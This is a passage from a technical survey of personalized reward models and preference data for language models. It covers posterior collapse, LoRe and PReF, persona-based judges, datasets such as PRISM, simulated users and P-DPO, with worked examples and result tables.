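The penalty can also be too easy to satisfy. An encoder that returns the prior for every user reduces the penalty to zero, and the decoder can still predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone. Early in training, z is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the text. Once it does, changing z has little effect on the loss, and the encoder gets almost no signal for improving its descriptions of users.

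This failure is posterior collapse, which researchers already knew from other models with the same structure. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports it in preference learning. A collapsed model accepts a user's choices as input, but they don't affect its scores. The collapse is easy to miss because the model's accuracy is close to that of an ordinary pooled model.

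To detect collapse, Kim and Kim simulate a user with the opposite preferences for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of the user's comparisons, then run the encoder again. In a successful run on Pets, the swap reversed the signs of the means and left the standard deviations almost unchanged. In a collapsed run, neither changed, so the encoder gave a cat lover and a dog lover the same vector.

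Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, trains the encoder to produce the pattern from the successful run. It adds this loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

The vectors μ and ℓ hold the means and the logarithms of the variances for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ hold the same quantities for the swapped user. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore zero when swapping reverses the direction of μ and leaves the direction of ℓ unchanged. If both users get the same non-zero means, the first part of the loss is at its maximum of 1. Setting η = 0.1 gives the means more weight than the variances.

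The method also changes how the system forms and uses z. A single bell curve may describe the possible users poorly when they fall into several types, so two further steps reshape it:

new z = shift(z, c_d) + scale(z, c_s) × z

Here the encoder produces one summary from the real choices and another from the swapped choices; c_d is half their difference, and c_s is half their sum. Swapping the choices reverses the sign of c_d but leaves c_s unchanged, so c_d represents the direction of the user's preferences. The decoder uses z to scale and shift the response's embedding, whereas VPL appends z to it.

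Kim and Kim tested the method on their own versions of the UltraFeedback-P data with two Llama 3 models.

| Reward model | Two types, 3B model | Four types, 3B model | Two types, 8B model | Four types, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 62.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 62.4% | 57.0% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 63.3% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The gain is four to five points with four user types but only about one point with two. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues, whose pooled model scored 50% on two types. A pooled model can reach 62% only if the data contain something a shared ranking can learn, such as pairs on which the two types agree.

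To measure collapse, Kim and Kim counted the active entries of the user vector, meaning those whose means varied noticeably between users. With four types, VPL had no active entries at any of three penalty weights, while the new method had between 77% and 96%. With two types, VPL on the 3B model collapsed at the smallest penalty weight but had 88% of its entries active at a weight ten times larger, so a heavy penalty cannot be the only cause of collapse. Accuracy was 62.4% with the active entries and 62.0% without, which suggests that a user vector can vary between users without containing anything useful about their preferences.

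The swap loss's own contribution is uncertain. Removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the 8B model with four types, but by three points on the 3B model. The reshaping steps also use swapped choices, so a version without the loss still gets some help from the comparison.

When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, the full method on the 3B model still scored 61.4%, compared with 61.6% on clean data. Having only two to four choices per user hurt more, reducing the score to 58.1% and the method's advantage over the pooled model from 4.5 points to 1.2.

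### Combining features that all users share

A simpler kind of personal reward model describes each response by a few features and lets users differ only in how much weight they give them:

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uJ φ_J(x, y)

All users share the features φ, but each user u has their own weights w_u. In the college example, suppose the features measure how well a response addresses cost and reputation. The financial-aid response has the values (2, 1), and the reputation response has (1, 2). A student with weights (1, 0) scores them 2 and 1, while a student with weights (0, 1) scores them 1 and 2. A student who cares somewhat more about cost might have weights (0.6, 0.4) and score them 1.6 and 1.4. The formula can describe this student without adding a third type of user.

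*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the features from users' recorded choices, so nobody has to name them in advance. It starts from an existing reward model and replaces the last layer, which returns one score, with a layer that returns several, which serve as the features. It trains this layer together with the weights of all the users in the training data, averaging the loss within each user so that people with many recorded choices do not dominate. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

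LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. If one feature rewards length, LoRe cannot give it a negative weight for a user who wants short answers, so it needs another feature that rewards brevity. Shenfeld and colleagues' version, PReF, allows weights of either sign and penalizes the sum of their squares to discourage large ones.

Learning features and weights together is harder than learning either alone because the model multiplies one unknown by another. Predictions stay the same if every feature is doubled and every weight halved, or if two features are replaced with mixtures of them and the weights are adjusted to match. Training can also settle on a poor solution, depending on the random starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start with a table of users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They use singular value decomposition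 to find the few patterns that explain most of the choices. These patterns give starting values for the features and weights, which training then refines with the Bradley–Terry loss. Results varied much more between runs without these starting values.

This starting point requires different people to judge the same pairs of responses. In the PRISM dataset, about 1,500 people from many countries rated responses in their own conversations, so their judgements don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the missing judgements, which gave about 50 per prompt. LoRe can use the original data because it computes features from the text of any response. Both methods also need training users whose preferences differ enough to separate the features. If everyone gave the features the same weights, the methods could learn only one combined score.

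PAL, an earlier method that Bose and colleagues describe and test, builds users from prototypes. In one version, every user has an ideal point, and the best response is the one nearest to it:

distance(x, y, u) = ‖f(e(x, y)) − f(Q w_u)‖²

Here e(x, y) is the response's embedding, the columns of Q are the prototypes, and w_u contains the weight of each prototype in the user's ideal point. The learned function f maps the embedding and the ideal point into a space where a greater distance between them should mean the user dislikes the response more. All users share the prototypes and f, but each has their own w_u.

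An ideal point can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. If answers are 1, 2 and 3 pages long, a user whose ideal length is 2 pages will like the middle one best. A weight on length would favour either the longest or the shortest answer, depending on its sign. LoRe can represent the same preference only if it learns a feature that is highest for answers of medium length. In PAL's other version, the ideal point depends on the prompt and the reward is a weighted sum, so this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

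### How much a few choices reveal

With the features fixed, fitting a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. An example with one feature shows how much the system can learn from a few choices. Suppose the feature measures attention to cost, and the financial-aid response scores one unit higher on it than the reputation response. A new student's weight on this feature, w, is unknown. Before the student makes any choices, the system assumes that w comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so it gives the financial-aid response a 50% chance of being chosen.

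After n choices that all favour the response with more about cost, each between responses one unit apart, the best estimate minimizes

n · ln(1 + exp(−w)) + w²/2

The first part rewards agreement with the choices, and the second part pulls w towards zero. At the minimum, the two balance:

n · (1 − σ(w)) = w

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so σ(w) is the predicted probability that the student chooses the financial-aid response. For one choice, the solution is about 0.40, which predicts 60%. For five, it is about 1.18, which predicts 76%.

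| Choices for the cost-focused response | Choices against it | Estimated weight | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 20 | 0 | 2.13 | 89% |

Without the prior, a single choice would send the estimated weight to infinity, and the system would predict the student's preference with complete certainty. Even with the prior, the estimate of 1.18 is rough. Its standard deviation is about 0.73, only a quarter less than before the student made any choices, so probabilities from about 44% to 93% remain plausible.

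The choices in the example are also unusually informative. A choice between two responses that mention cost equally gives no information about this weight, so selecting questions carefully can save the user effort. A model with six features would have to estimate six weights from the same five choices. The calculation helps explain why methods with few personal parameters suit new users, and why large gains from three or four choices need careful checking.

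### Results for shared features

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with other reward models on three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users, who each score responses with a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. The summarization data come from 40 workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and PRISM contains choices from 1,286 people. The table gives accuracy for users who were not in the training data. The PersonalLLM row uses the setting where users differ most, and the summarization rows differ in how many choices each training user supplied.

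| Data | Choices from each new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Summaries, 100 choices per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Summaries, 150 choices per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users suit LoRe especially well because their preferences are weighted mixtures of reward models, as LoRe assumes. On the summarization data, which come from real workers, LoRe's lead over the pooled model fell from about six points to two when the training users supplied more data. The pooled model had lacked enough data as well as information about users.

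The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for so few choices. In the worked example, the system would still be far from certain after four consistent choices about a single feature, and each PRISM user had several weights to estimate. Some of the gain may come from better shared features rather than from each user's own weights. Testing the model with the same average weights for every new user would show how much.

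*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* later compared the same methods on PersonalLLM with very diverse users and reported a different result. For new users, the pooled model scored 90.5%, ahead of PAL at 89.3%, LoRe at 88.6%, VPL at 86.9% and PReF at 81.1%. The paper's own method scored 95.1%. PReF had scored 94.4% on users from the training data, so its features and weights fitted those users well but transferred poorly to new ones. The pooled model scored four points higher than in the experiments by Bose and colleagues, a difference more than half the size of LoRe's original lead. In both comparisons, the highest score went to the method developed by the researchers who ran the comparison. Neither comparison is a good basis for choosing between these designs.

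Unlike most of its rivals, PReF has been tested with people. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the features from 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a taste for concise or informal answers. They then recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 choices to set the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's standard answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

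Features from simulated users can therefore be useful for real ones. The personal weights may not have caused the whole gain, since some of the revisions might have pleased almost anyone. A fairer test would also show volunteers an answer adapted to someone else.

### Describing the user in words

A user vector is hard for a person to read, and the features in PReF have no names until someone supplies them. A system can instead store what it has learned as text. The personal reward model then becomes

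r(x, y, u) = score(x, y, d_u)

where d_u is a description of the user. A language model reads the description along with the prompt and response and judges how well the response suits that user. The language model is shared, and only the description is personal.

SynthesizeMe infers a persona, a short written description of the user, from the user's past choices. If a student has chosen several answers about costs, the system might write that she wants practical information and needs to keep expenses down. Given the college question, the judge would then favour the response about financial aid. The persona serves the same purpose as the user vector in VPL, but a language model can apply it to topics that the choices never covered because the model has already learned what the words mean.

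The same flexibility makes it easy to infer too much. Choosing an answer about grants might mean that the student has little money, that she is comparing offers for a friend, or that the other answer was badly written. In the worked example, one choice moved the prediction only from 50% to 60%. A sentence such as "she is on a low income" leaves out that uncertainty, and the judge may treat it as a fact in later conversations about housing or health.

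A developer can check a persona by holding back some of the user's choices and testing whether the persona predicts them. A few choices make a weak test, because a persona with no information about the user would get at least four out of five right 19% of the time by luck. If the system wrote ten such personas and kept the best, the chance that the best one did that well could be much higher.

P-GenRM (2026) generates evaluation criteria for each user, drawing also on users with similar preferences. For the college question, the criteria might ask whether a response states the full cost, explains how to apply for aid and avoids assuming that parents will pay. Criteria written for a specific question can be more precise than a general persona. They also show why one response scored higher than another, if the judge actually follows them.

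Borrowing from similar users works much like the prior in the worked example. Suppose people similar to the new student give attention to cost an average weight of 1. If the system centres its prior at 1 instead of 0, a single choice for the financial-aid response gives an estimated weight of 1.23 and a probability of 77%. With the right group, the system learns as much from one choice as it did from five without a group.

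If the group is wrong, the same assumption makes the system slower to learn the student's preference. After the student chooses the reputation response once, the estimate is still 0.40, so the system predicts that the student will choose financial aid 60% of the time. A second such choice brings the prediction down to 50%. These figures illustrate the principle, but P-GenRM works with language and does not perform this calculation.

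Users can also write their own descriptions. Participants in PRISM wrote instructions for how an assistant should behave, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared these with PReF. Responses that followed the instructions beat non-personalized responses 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses beat them 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. The test gave PReF an advantage, though, because language models both simulated the choices it learned from and judged the results. The written instructions may have matched the participants' real preferences better than those of the simulated judges.

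### Data, interpretability and cost

| | VPL and Swap-guided Preference Learning | LoRe and PReF | SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal part | A vector, with 512 or 1,024 entries in the language experiments | A few weights | Text |
| Information from a new user | Up to 8 choices in the language experiments | About 4 to 50 choices in the experiments | Past choices |
| What a person can inspect | Which users have similar vectors | The weights, once the features have labels | The persona or criteria |
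| Adding a user | One pass through the encoder | A small logistic regression | Writing a description with a language model |
| Scoring a response for one more user | Another pass through a small decoder | One weighted sum | Another judgement by a language model |

The choice between an encoder and shared features depends partly on how much data each user provides. Shenfeld and colleagues scored VPL at 78% and PReF at 77% after five answers from their simulated users. After twenty answers, VPL reached 80% and PReF 85%. PAL scored 56% and 61%. An encoder learns in advance how to interpret a few choices, but its parameters stay fixed when a user supplies more. PReF refits its logistic regression to all of the user's answers, so it can keep improving.

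Shared features are hard to interpret on their own, so Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each one based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", close to the traits they had given the simulated users. Real users' traits are not known in advance, so their labels cannot be checked this way, and different mixtures of features can make identical predictions. A label therefore summarises what the model has learned and may not match any trait that users would recognise in themselves.

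Text is the easiest to inspect and correct. A student can delete a sentence that says she has a low income, but she would not know which of 1,024 numbers to change. Readable text can still mislead if the judge's scores barely depend on it. As in the swap test for posterior collapse, replacing one user's description with another's shows whether the scores change.

The difference in compute grows with the number of users. To score one response for a thousand people, LoRe needs one pass through the language model and then a thousand weighted sums. A judge that reads descriptions needs a thousand language-model calls, each with a different description in the prompt. Such a judge may be acceptable when an assistant compares a few drafts for one person, but when a developer wants to score millions of responses while training a policy, a user vector or a short list of weights takes much less compute.

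## Collecting preferences from individual users

A personal reward model learns from records that contain a prompt, a chosen response, a rejected response and an identifier for the person who made the choice. Each person must appear in several records, since the model has to learn which preferences occur together in the same person.

Anonymous records can't show whether a user's choice on one question predicts the same user's choice on another, no matter how many are collected. Suppose students choose between two answers about colleges and later between two answers about housing. On each question, half of them pick the answer that deals with cost. If the same students picked cost both times, a student's first choice predicts the second perfectly. If the students who picked cost the first time split evenly on the second question, the first choice doesn't help predict the second. The anonymous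 records are identical in both cases.

Most public preference data are anonymous. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness), Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors vote between models) and WildChat (a collection of chatbot conversations) lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about users.

### Real and simulated sources

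*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) collected preferences by asking people directly, as did *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), which introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) used votes on Reddit. Other datasets simulate the users, the choices or both, including PersonalLLM, *PERSONA* (2024) and AlignX, which was introduced in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li et al., 2025).

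| Dataset | Users | Preference data | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries | 68,371 rated responses, about 46 per person | The users |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons, with many conversations per annotator | The users |
| ComPRed, the dataset for ComPO | 187 Reddit communities | 1,371,271 training pairs, about 7,300 per community | Votes by community members |
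| PersonalLLM | Simulated, in any number | As many choices as a developer wants | Weighted mixtures of ten reward models |
| PERSONA | Personas based on US census survey records | Choices generated for each persona | Language models |
| AlignX | Profiles covering 90 kinds of preference | 1,311,622 examples | AI |

PRISM participants first completed a survey about themselves, in which they also wrote short instructions for how an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. At the start of each conversation, the participant wrote a prompt and rated up to four responses from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each later turn.

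The 46 ratings per person are less informative than 46 separate choices because they come from only five or six conversations. Four ratings of one prompt yield six pairwise comparisons, but all six concern the same topic, and some can be inferred from the others. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep responses under about 50 words, so that length would not influence the ratings. PRISM is therefore a poor source for learning how long an answer someone wants, even though differing tastes in length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements in the two datasets described earlier.

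Community Alignment has two features that PRISM lacks. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so a developer can compare users on the same responses. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

ComPRed treats a whole community as the "user". Kumar and colleagues took questions from Reddit forums and paired comments replying to them. They counted one comment as preferred if it received at least twice as many upvotes as the other despite being posted later, since early comments have longer to collect votes. They discarded posters' identifiers, partly for privacy. A model trained on these data can learn that members of a forum for historians prefer cited sources, but not that one historian prefers short answers.

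Giving a reward model information about the community improved its accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 64.5% on forums about gender and from 66.1% to 66.2% on forums about science. The question itself often indicates the community, which may partly explain why the gains were small.

AlignX is the largest dataset of preference examples intended for individual users in the table after ComPRed, but its title can be misleading because Guan and colleagues list AI, not people, as the source of its rankings.

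### What simulated users can establish

With simulated users, developers know the true preferences and can check whether a method recovers them. They can also vary the number of choices, add errors or change the mix of users, which would be slow and expensive with people. These experiments show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, and a method that fails under those conditions is unlikely to work with real users.

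Simulated users cannot show how real preferences vary or how large each group of users is, because the developer decides both. PersonalLLM simulates users with mixtures of reward models, partly because users simulated by giving a language model different personas had much less varied preferences.

PRISM-X compared simulated users with the people they represented. The researchers invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 each talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using that person's demographics, written instructions and description of their values.

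The simulation reproduced the average ranking of the four models almost exactly, with a correlation of at least 0.98. It was much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's own conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. As a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues found that a participant's top-rated model was also their top-ranked one in the same session 69% of the time.

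GPT-4o also favored the model listed first, a bias that people lacked. After its own conversations, it ranked the first of the four models best 45% of the time and the last 7% of the time, while participants chose each position 23% to 29% of the time. A personal reward model trained on such choices could learn the effects of listing order as user preferences, unless the developer shuffles the order. The simulated users also differed less from one another in what they talked about, and they avoided subjects such as abortion that some participants raised.

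GPT-4o with a written profile is a simple user simulator, and better simulators may match people more closely. Basing simulated users on real answers appears to help. *PLURAL* (2026) compared two ways of generating about 5,500 preference examples for India. Training on examples based on real survey answers reduced a model's average error by 18.1%, while training on examples based on invented personas reduced it by 7%.

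Simulated users are useful for finding faults in a personalization method and for roughly comparing models, but showing that the method predicts what a particular person wants requires choices made by real people.

### Which users the data must include

A large sample can still miss a preference that matters to later users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies this problem for reward models like LoRe and PReF, which score a response as w_u · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a set of features shared by all users and w_u is the weights user u gives them.

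In each round of Kang's setting, the system receives a prompt from one of its users, offers some responses, records which one the user picks, and refits the features and weights. The regret for that round is the difference in reward to that user between the best response and the one the model ranks highest.

Kang's condition is that the users' weight vectors must together span the reward directions that can change the best response. To state it in symbols, let g(x, y) be the error in the learned features for a response, measured relative to the reference model's average response. This error changes user u's score by w_u · g, so choices can reveal it only if w_u · g differs from zero for somebody. The average squared change is

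E[(w_u · g)²] = E[gᵀ G g], where G = E[w_u w_uᵀ]

The condition requires this average to stay above some positive number for every error that would give users a worse response while leaving their weights almost unchanged. The condition holds if G has full rank, meaning the users' weight vectors span all the features.

If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit for any number of rounds T. Kang proves that if it fails, any method in a broad class has worst-case total regret of at least a constant times log T. The average loss per round could still shrink towards zero, because log T grows slowly, but the system would keep making mistakes.

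Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and the training data come from two students. One wants detail and the other dislikes it, and neither cares about warmth, so their weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the model has learned the detail feature correctly but its warmth feature is off by 0.5, then g = (0, 0.5) and w_u · g is zero for both students. The model can therefore predict every choice they make even though its warmth feature is wrong.

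Suppose both students also like warmth, so their weights are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The same error changes each student's score by 0.5, so the average squared change is 0.25. The students still differ only on detail, but their choices provide information about both features. At least some training users therefore need to care about warmth, but they don't need to disagree about it.

If only one user in a hundred cares about warmth, with weights (0, 1), the average falls to 0.0025. The condition still holds, but Kang's limit on total regret grows as the evidence of an error weakens. A developer who expects a rare preference to matter can recruit more people who hold it. Balancing the sample by age or nationality helps only if those characteristics correlate with the preference.

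In the first example, the model has not learned about warmth. This does not harm the two training students, because neither cares about warmth, but it does harm a new student who does. Kang's theorem assumes a finite set of users who keep supplying choices, and its regret measure covers only those users, so it gives no guarantee for the new student.

It also assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution and that each user's best response beats the second-best by a minimum margin. If users start asking about health instead of colleges, features learned from the old prompts may no longer describe the responses well. The margin assumption fails when the two best responses are nearly equally good, although choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

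If each user's best response leads by a fixed margin, an error in the features that barely changes any user's scores cannot change which response comes first. It is therefore hard to construct a case where the diversity condition fails and this harms the users the theorem covers. Kang's result for a fixed dataset does not assume diversity. It uses only the margin and some technical conditions to show that the number of choices needed for an expected regret of ε grows as log(1/ε). The diversity condition seems most useful as a warning about future users, although the theorem does not cover them.

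Kang also ran simulations with ten users and ten features, and total regret flattened out as predicted. But the simulations ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, so they do not show that a system can learn the features and weights from the few dozen choices a real person might make.

### Which responses to offer

Even a diverse group of users cannot reveal a preference if the responses they choose between don't differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the users' choices won't show who would have preferred a religious one.

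Before building Community Alignment, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as tradition or self-expression, and preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

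Developers usually obtain several responses by sampling from the model repeatedly, with some randomness in word choice. On average, only 15% of four-response sets sampled this way included a response that reflected traditional values. When researchers instead asked a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, without naming any particular values, the figure rose to 60%.

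The researchers also trained models to follow each kind of value, using four standard methods. All four worked better with responses that a single model had written to be diverse than with ordinary samples from 21 models. For the college question, a developer could ask for one answer about cost, one about reputation and one about student life, instead of sampling three versions of the same advice.

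### Choosing questions that separate users

Once the responses vary enough, a developer can ask fewer questions by choosing them for each user. Suppose a student either wants detail or doesn't, either wants warmth or doesn't, and cares more about either cost or reputation. That gives eight kinds of student, which the system initially treats as equally likely.

If the student always chooses according to her preferences, her choice between a detailed and a brief answer rules out four of the eight possibilities. Two more questions, about warmth and cost, identify her preferences. A comparison is less informative if only one of the eight kinds of student would choose the first answer. Seven times out of eight, her choice rules out just one possibility, so an average of 6.25 remain, compared with four after the question about detail.

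Real choices contain errors, so a system should adjust probabilities instead of ruling possibilities out. The expected information from a question, in bits, is

gain = H(average of p_h) − average of H(p_h)

where p_h is the probability that a student of kind h chooses the first answer, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain a choice is. If students follow their preferences 90% of the time, the question about detail is worth 0.53 bits and the question that singles out one kind of student is worth 0.25. A question on which every student would choose at random is worth nothing, even though the system is completely unsure of the answer. A random draw from equal numbers of these three kinds of question would be worth 0.26 bits on average, about half as much as the best one.

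Information about a user is useful only if it can change what the assistant does. In the earlier Pell Grant example, 20% of users had low incomes, and the best policy was to leave the grant out only when the chance of a low income fell below about 9%. Suppose the assistant offers one answer about part-time work and another about study abroad, and 60% of low-income users but only 40% of high-income users choose the one about work. If a user chooses study abroad, the chance that they have a low income falls to 14%, which is still above 9%. The assistant therefore includes the grant whichever answer the user chooses, so offering the choice has no benefit.

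If the proportions were 80% and 30%, choosing study abroad would lower the chance to 7%, and the assistant would leave out the grant. Average utility would rise from 0.92 to 0.936, a fifth of the gain from knowing every user's income. The developer has to weigh this gain against the time users spend answering.

In the experiments described earlier, VPL used up to eight choices for each user, and PReF used five to twenty. These are the numbers the researchers supplied or tested, not the minimum needed, and how much accuracy is enough depends on the task.

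*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) shows how the benefit of questioning a user changes with the number of questions. Its method, UserAlign, gives the user questions until it reaches a stopping threshold. On one set of responses, its win rate was 52% with no questions, 65% after one, 85% after an average of five and 96% after 21. On a second set, where the system used a more complex description of each response, it needed 34 questions to reach 86%. A few well-chosen questions can improve results substantially, but the number needed depends heavily on what the system has to distinguish.

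### Choices, ratings, edits and follow-up messages

Choices are easy to make and relate directly to the responses. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts them with a user's fixed attributes and interaction history, which reveal less directly what the user wants from a particular answer. The main weakness of choices is that they do not show how strong a preference is.

Ratings can show how strongly a user prefers one response to another. A user who rates two responses 90 and 85 probably cares less about the difference than one who rates them 90 and 20. Developers can also turn ratings into rankings, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings take more thought, are noisier and are harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 90. The 69% agreement between PRISM-X participants' ratings and rankings of the same conversations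 gives an idea of the noise.

Users' behaviour is easier to record than their stated judgements, but it is a less reliable guide to their preferences. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues checked which model participants wrote to first and which they wrote to most. These models matched participants' stated judgements only about 30–39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. A long conversation may mean that a user enjoys the answers, or that they have to keep clarifying the question.

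When a user edits a model's response, the edit shows what they wanted instead. If a student rewrites a paragraph to add the net cost of each college, a developer can treat the new version as chosen and the old one as rejected. But an edit that only corrects a wrong figure doesn't reveal an individual preference, because any user would want it corrected. People also have little reason to edit text they don't plan to use, so a system that learns only from edits will learn more about users' preferences for emails and essays than for advice.

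A user can request a specific change with almost no effort by writing a follow-up such as "shorter, please". But the request is only certain to apply to that answer, and a user who doesn't complain isn't necessarily satisfied. Written statements of general preference may also fail to predict what matters to a user in a particular answer. In PRISM, what participants called important in the survey was only weakly correlated with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses. A developer can use either a follow-up or a general statement to guess a user's preferences, then test the guess by offering a choice between two suitable answers.

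### Who gives feedback

Feedback on a deployed assistant comes only from users who choose to provide it. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 students prefer the financial-aid answer and 3,000 prefer the reputation answer. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second leave feedback, the developer receives 70 choices for financial aid and 90 for reputation, so the minority's preference appears to be the majority's.

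A personal reward model can still fit the 160 students who responded, because it uses each student's own choices. For the other 9,840, the system relies on its default assumption about new users. If that assumption comes from the recorded choices, most of these students will get the wrong answer. A developer who knew the two response rates could correct the totals by weighting each choice from the first group three times as heavily, but weighting cannot recover the preferences of a group that never responds.

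Paid studies avoid some of this selection but introduce other kinds. PRISM recruited English speakers through the paid online research platform Prolific. Its researchers matched samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US to census data and set quotas for other regions, but the full sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. About a third of the participants returned for PRISM-X, and they may be more interested in AI than those who did not.

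The way a system collects data may also affect who takes part. PRISM-X participants rated how acceptable they found several methods on a scale from 0 to 100. Methods that use preferences people deliberately provide, such as ratings and written instructions, averaged 74. Those that infer preferences from information such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. If users who dislike being profiled turn off the memory feature, the remaining data will underrepresent them and any preferences they share.

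Developers can reduce the bias in volunteered feedback by inviting a random sample of users to answer a few questions and following up with those who decline. Comparing the sample's answers with the volunteered feedback shows how much volunteers differ from other users. Some people will still refuse, so the developer has to decide what the assistant should do for users about whom it has almost no information.

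## Producing different responses for different users

A personal reward model only scores text, so users notice no difference until the system uses those scores to change its responses. Developers can personalize responses by training the model's weights, steering its choice of words as it generates text, or adding to the prompt. Training requires extra computation once, or once per user, while steering and longer prompts add computation to every response.

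### One policy with a vector for each user

In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train a language model together with a table of user vectors. They call the framework personalized RLHF (P-RLHF) and its version of direct preference optimization P-DPO. Each user vector fills a few token positions before the prompt (ten in their first experiments). The model processes these positions like words, although they match no word in its vocabulary. If users have described themselves in writing, the system adds that text too.

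The vector for user i has two parts:

e_i = e_0 + o_i

All users share the generic embedding e_0, and each user has their own offset o_i. Another version builds each user's vector as a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors, much as PAL represents users with prototypes.

Suppose user u chose response A over response B. P-DPO measures how far the policy has moved towards A since it left the reference model:

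m_u = β · ln[π(A|x, u)/π₀(A|x)] − β · ln[π(B|x, u)/π₀(B|x)]

It computes m_0 in the same way, with the generic embedding in place of the user's vector. The loss for this choice is

−α · ln σ(m_u) − (1 − α) · ln σ(m_0)

The term with m_u is the DPO loss for a policy conditioned on the user's identity, and the term with m_0 is ordinary pooled DPO. Li and colleagues weighted the two terms equally (α = 0.5). The pooled term prepares the model for unknown users, who are represented by e_0 alone. Without it, e_0 would have appeared in training only with a user's offset added.

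In the earlier example, students split 70–30 over the two college responses. If each student always makes the same choice and β is 0.5, the pooled term is lowest when m_0 equals the pooled score difference of 0.85. This raises an unknown student's probability of getting the financial-aid response from the reference model's 20% to 58%. For each known student, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards always giving the response that student chose.

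Li and colleagues tested this separation on summaries of Reddit posts. They took ten annotators' comparisons and replaced the real choices with simulated ones, so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO produced longer summaries than the starting model, in line with the majority's preference. P-DPO produced long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. With the generic embedding, its summaries were about as long as those from ordinary DPO.

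Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success because they match the theoretical optimum. If a user always picks the shorter response, the Bradley–Terry model can explain those choices only with an infinite difference in score, and the shortest possible response has no words. The result shows that P-DPO can separate users with conflicting preferences without a description of what they want. It also shows a danger of response shift, since the training data contained no empty summaries and the policy moved beyond the responses annotators had compared. A real person who prefers the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. Comparisons in which a very short response loses because it omits something important would teach the model when a summary is too short.

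A second experiment used six simulated users, each with one preference, such as concise or friendly answers. P-DPO's responses beat those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time. They also won 70% of comparisons with a model that had the user's true preference written in its prompt. GPT-4 both chose the preferred responses for training and judged the results, so part of the advantage may come from learning how GPT-4 interprets "concise" or "friendly".

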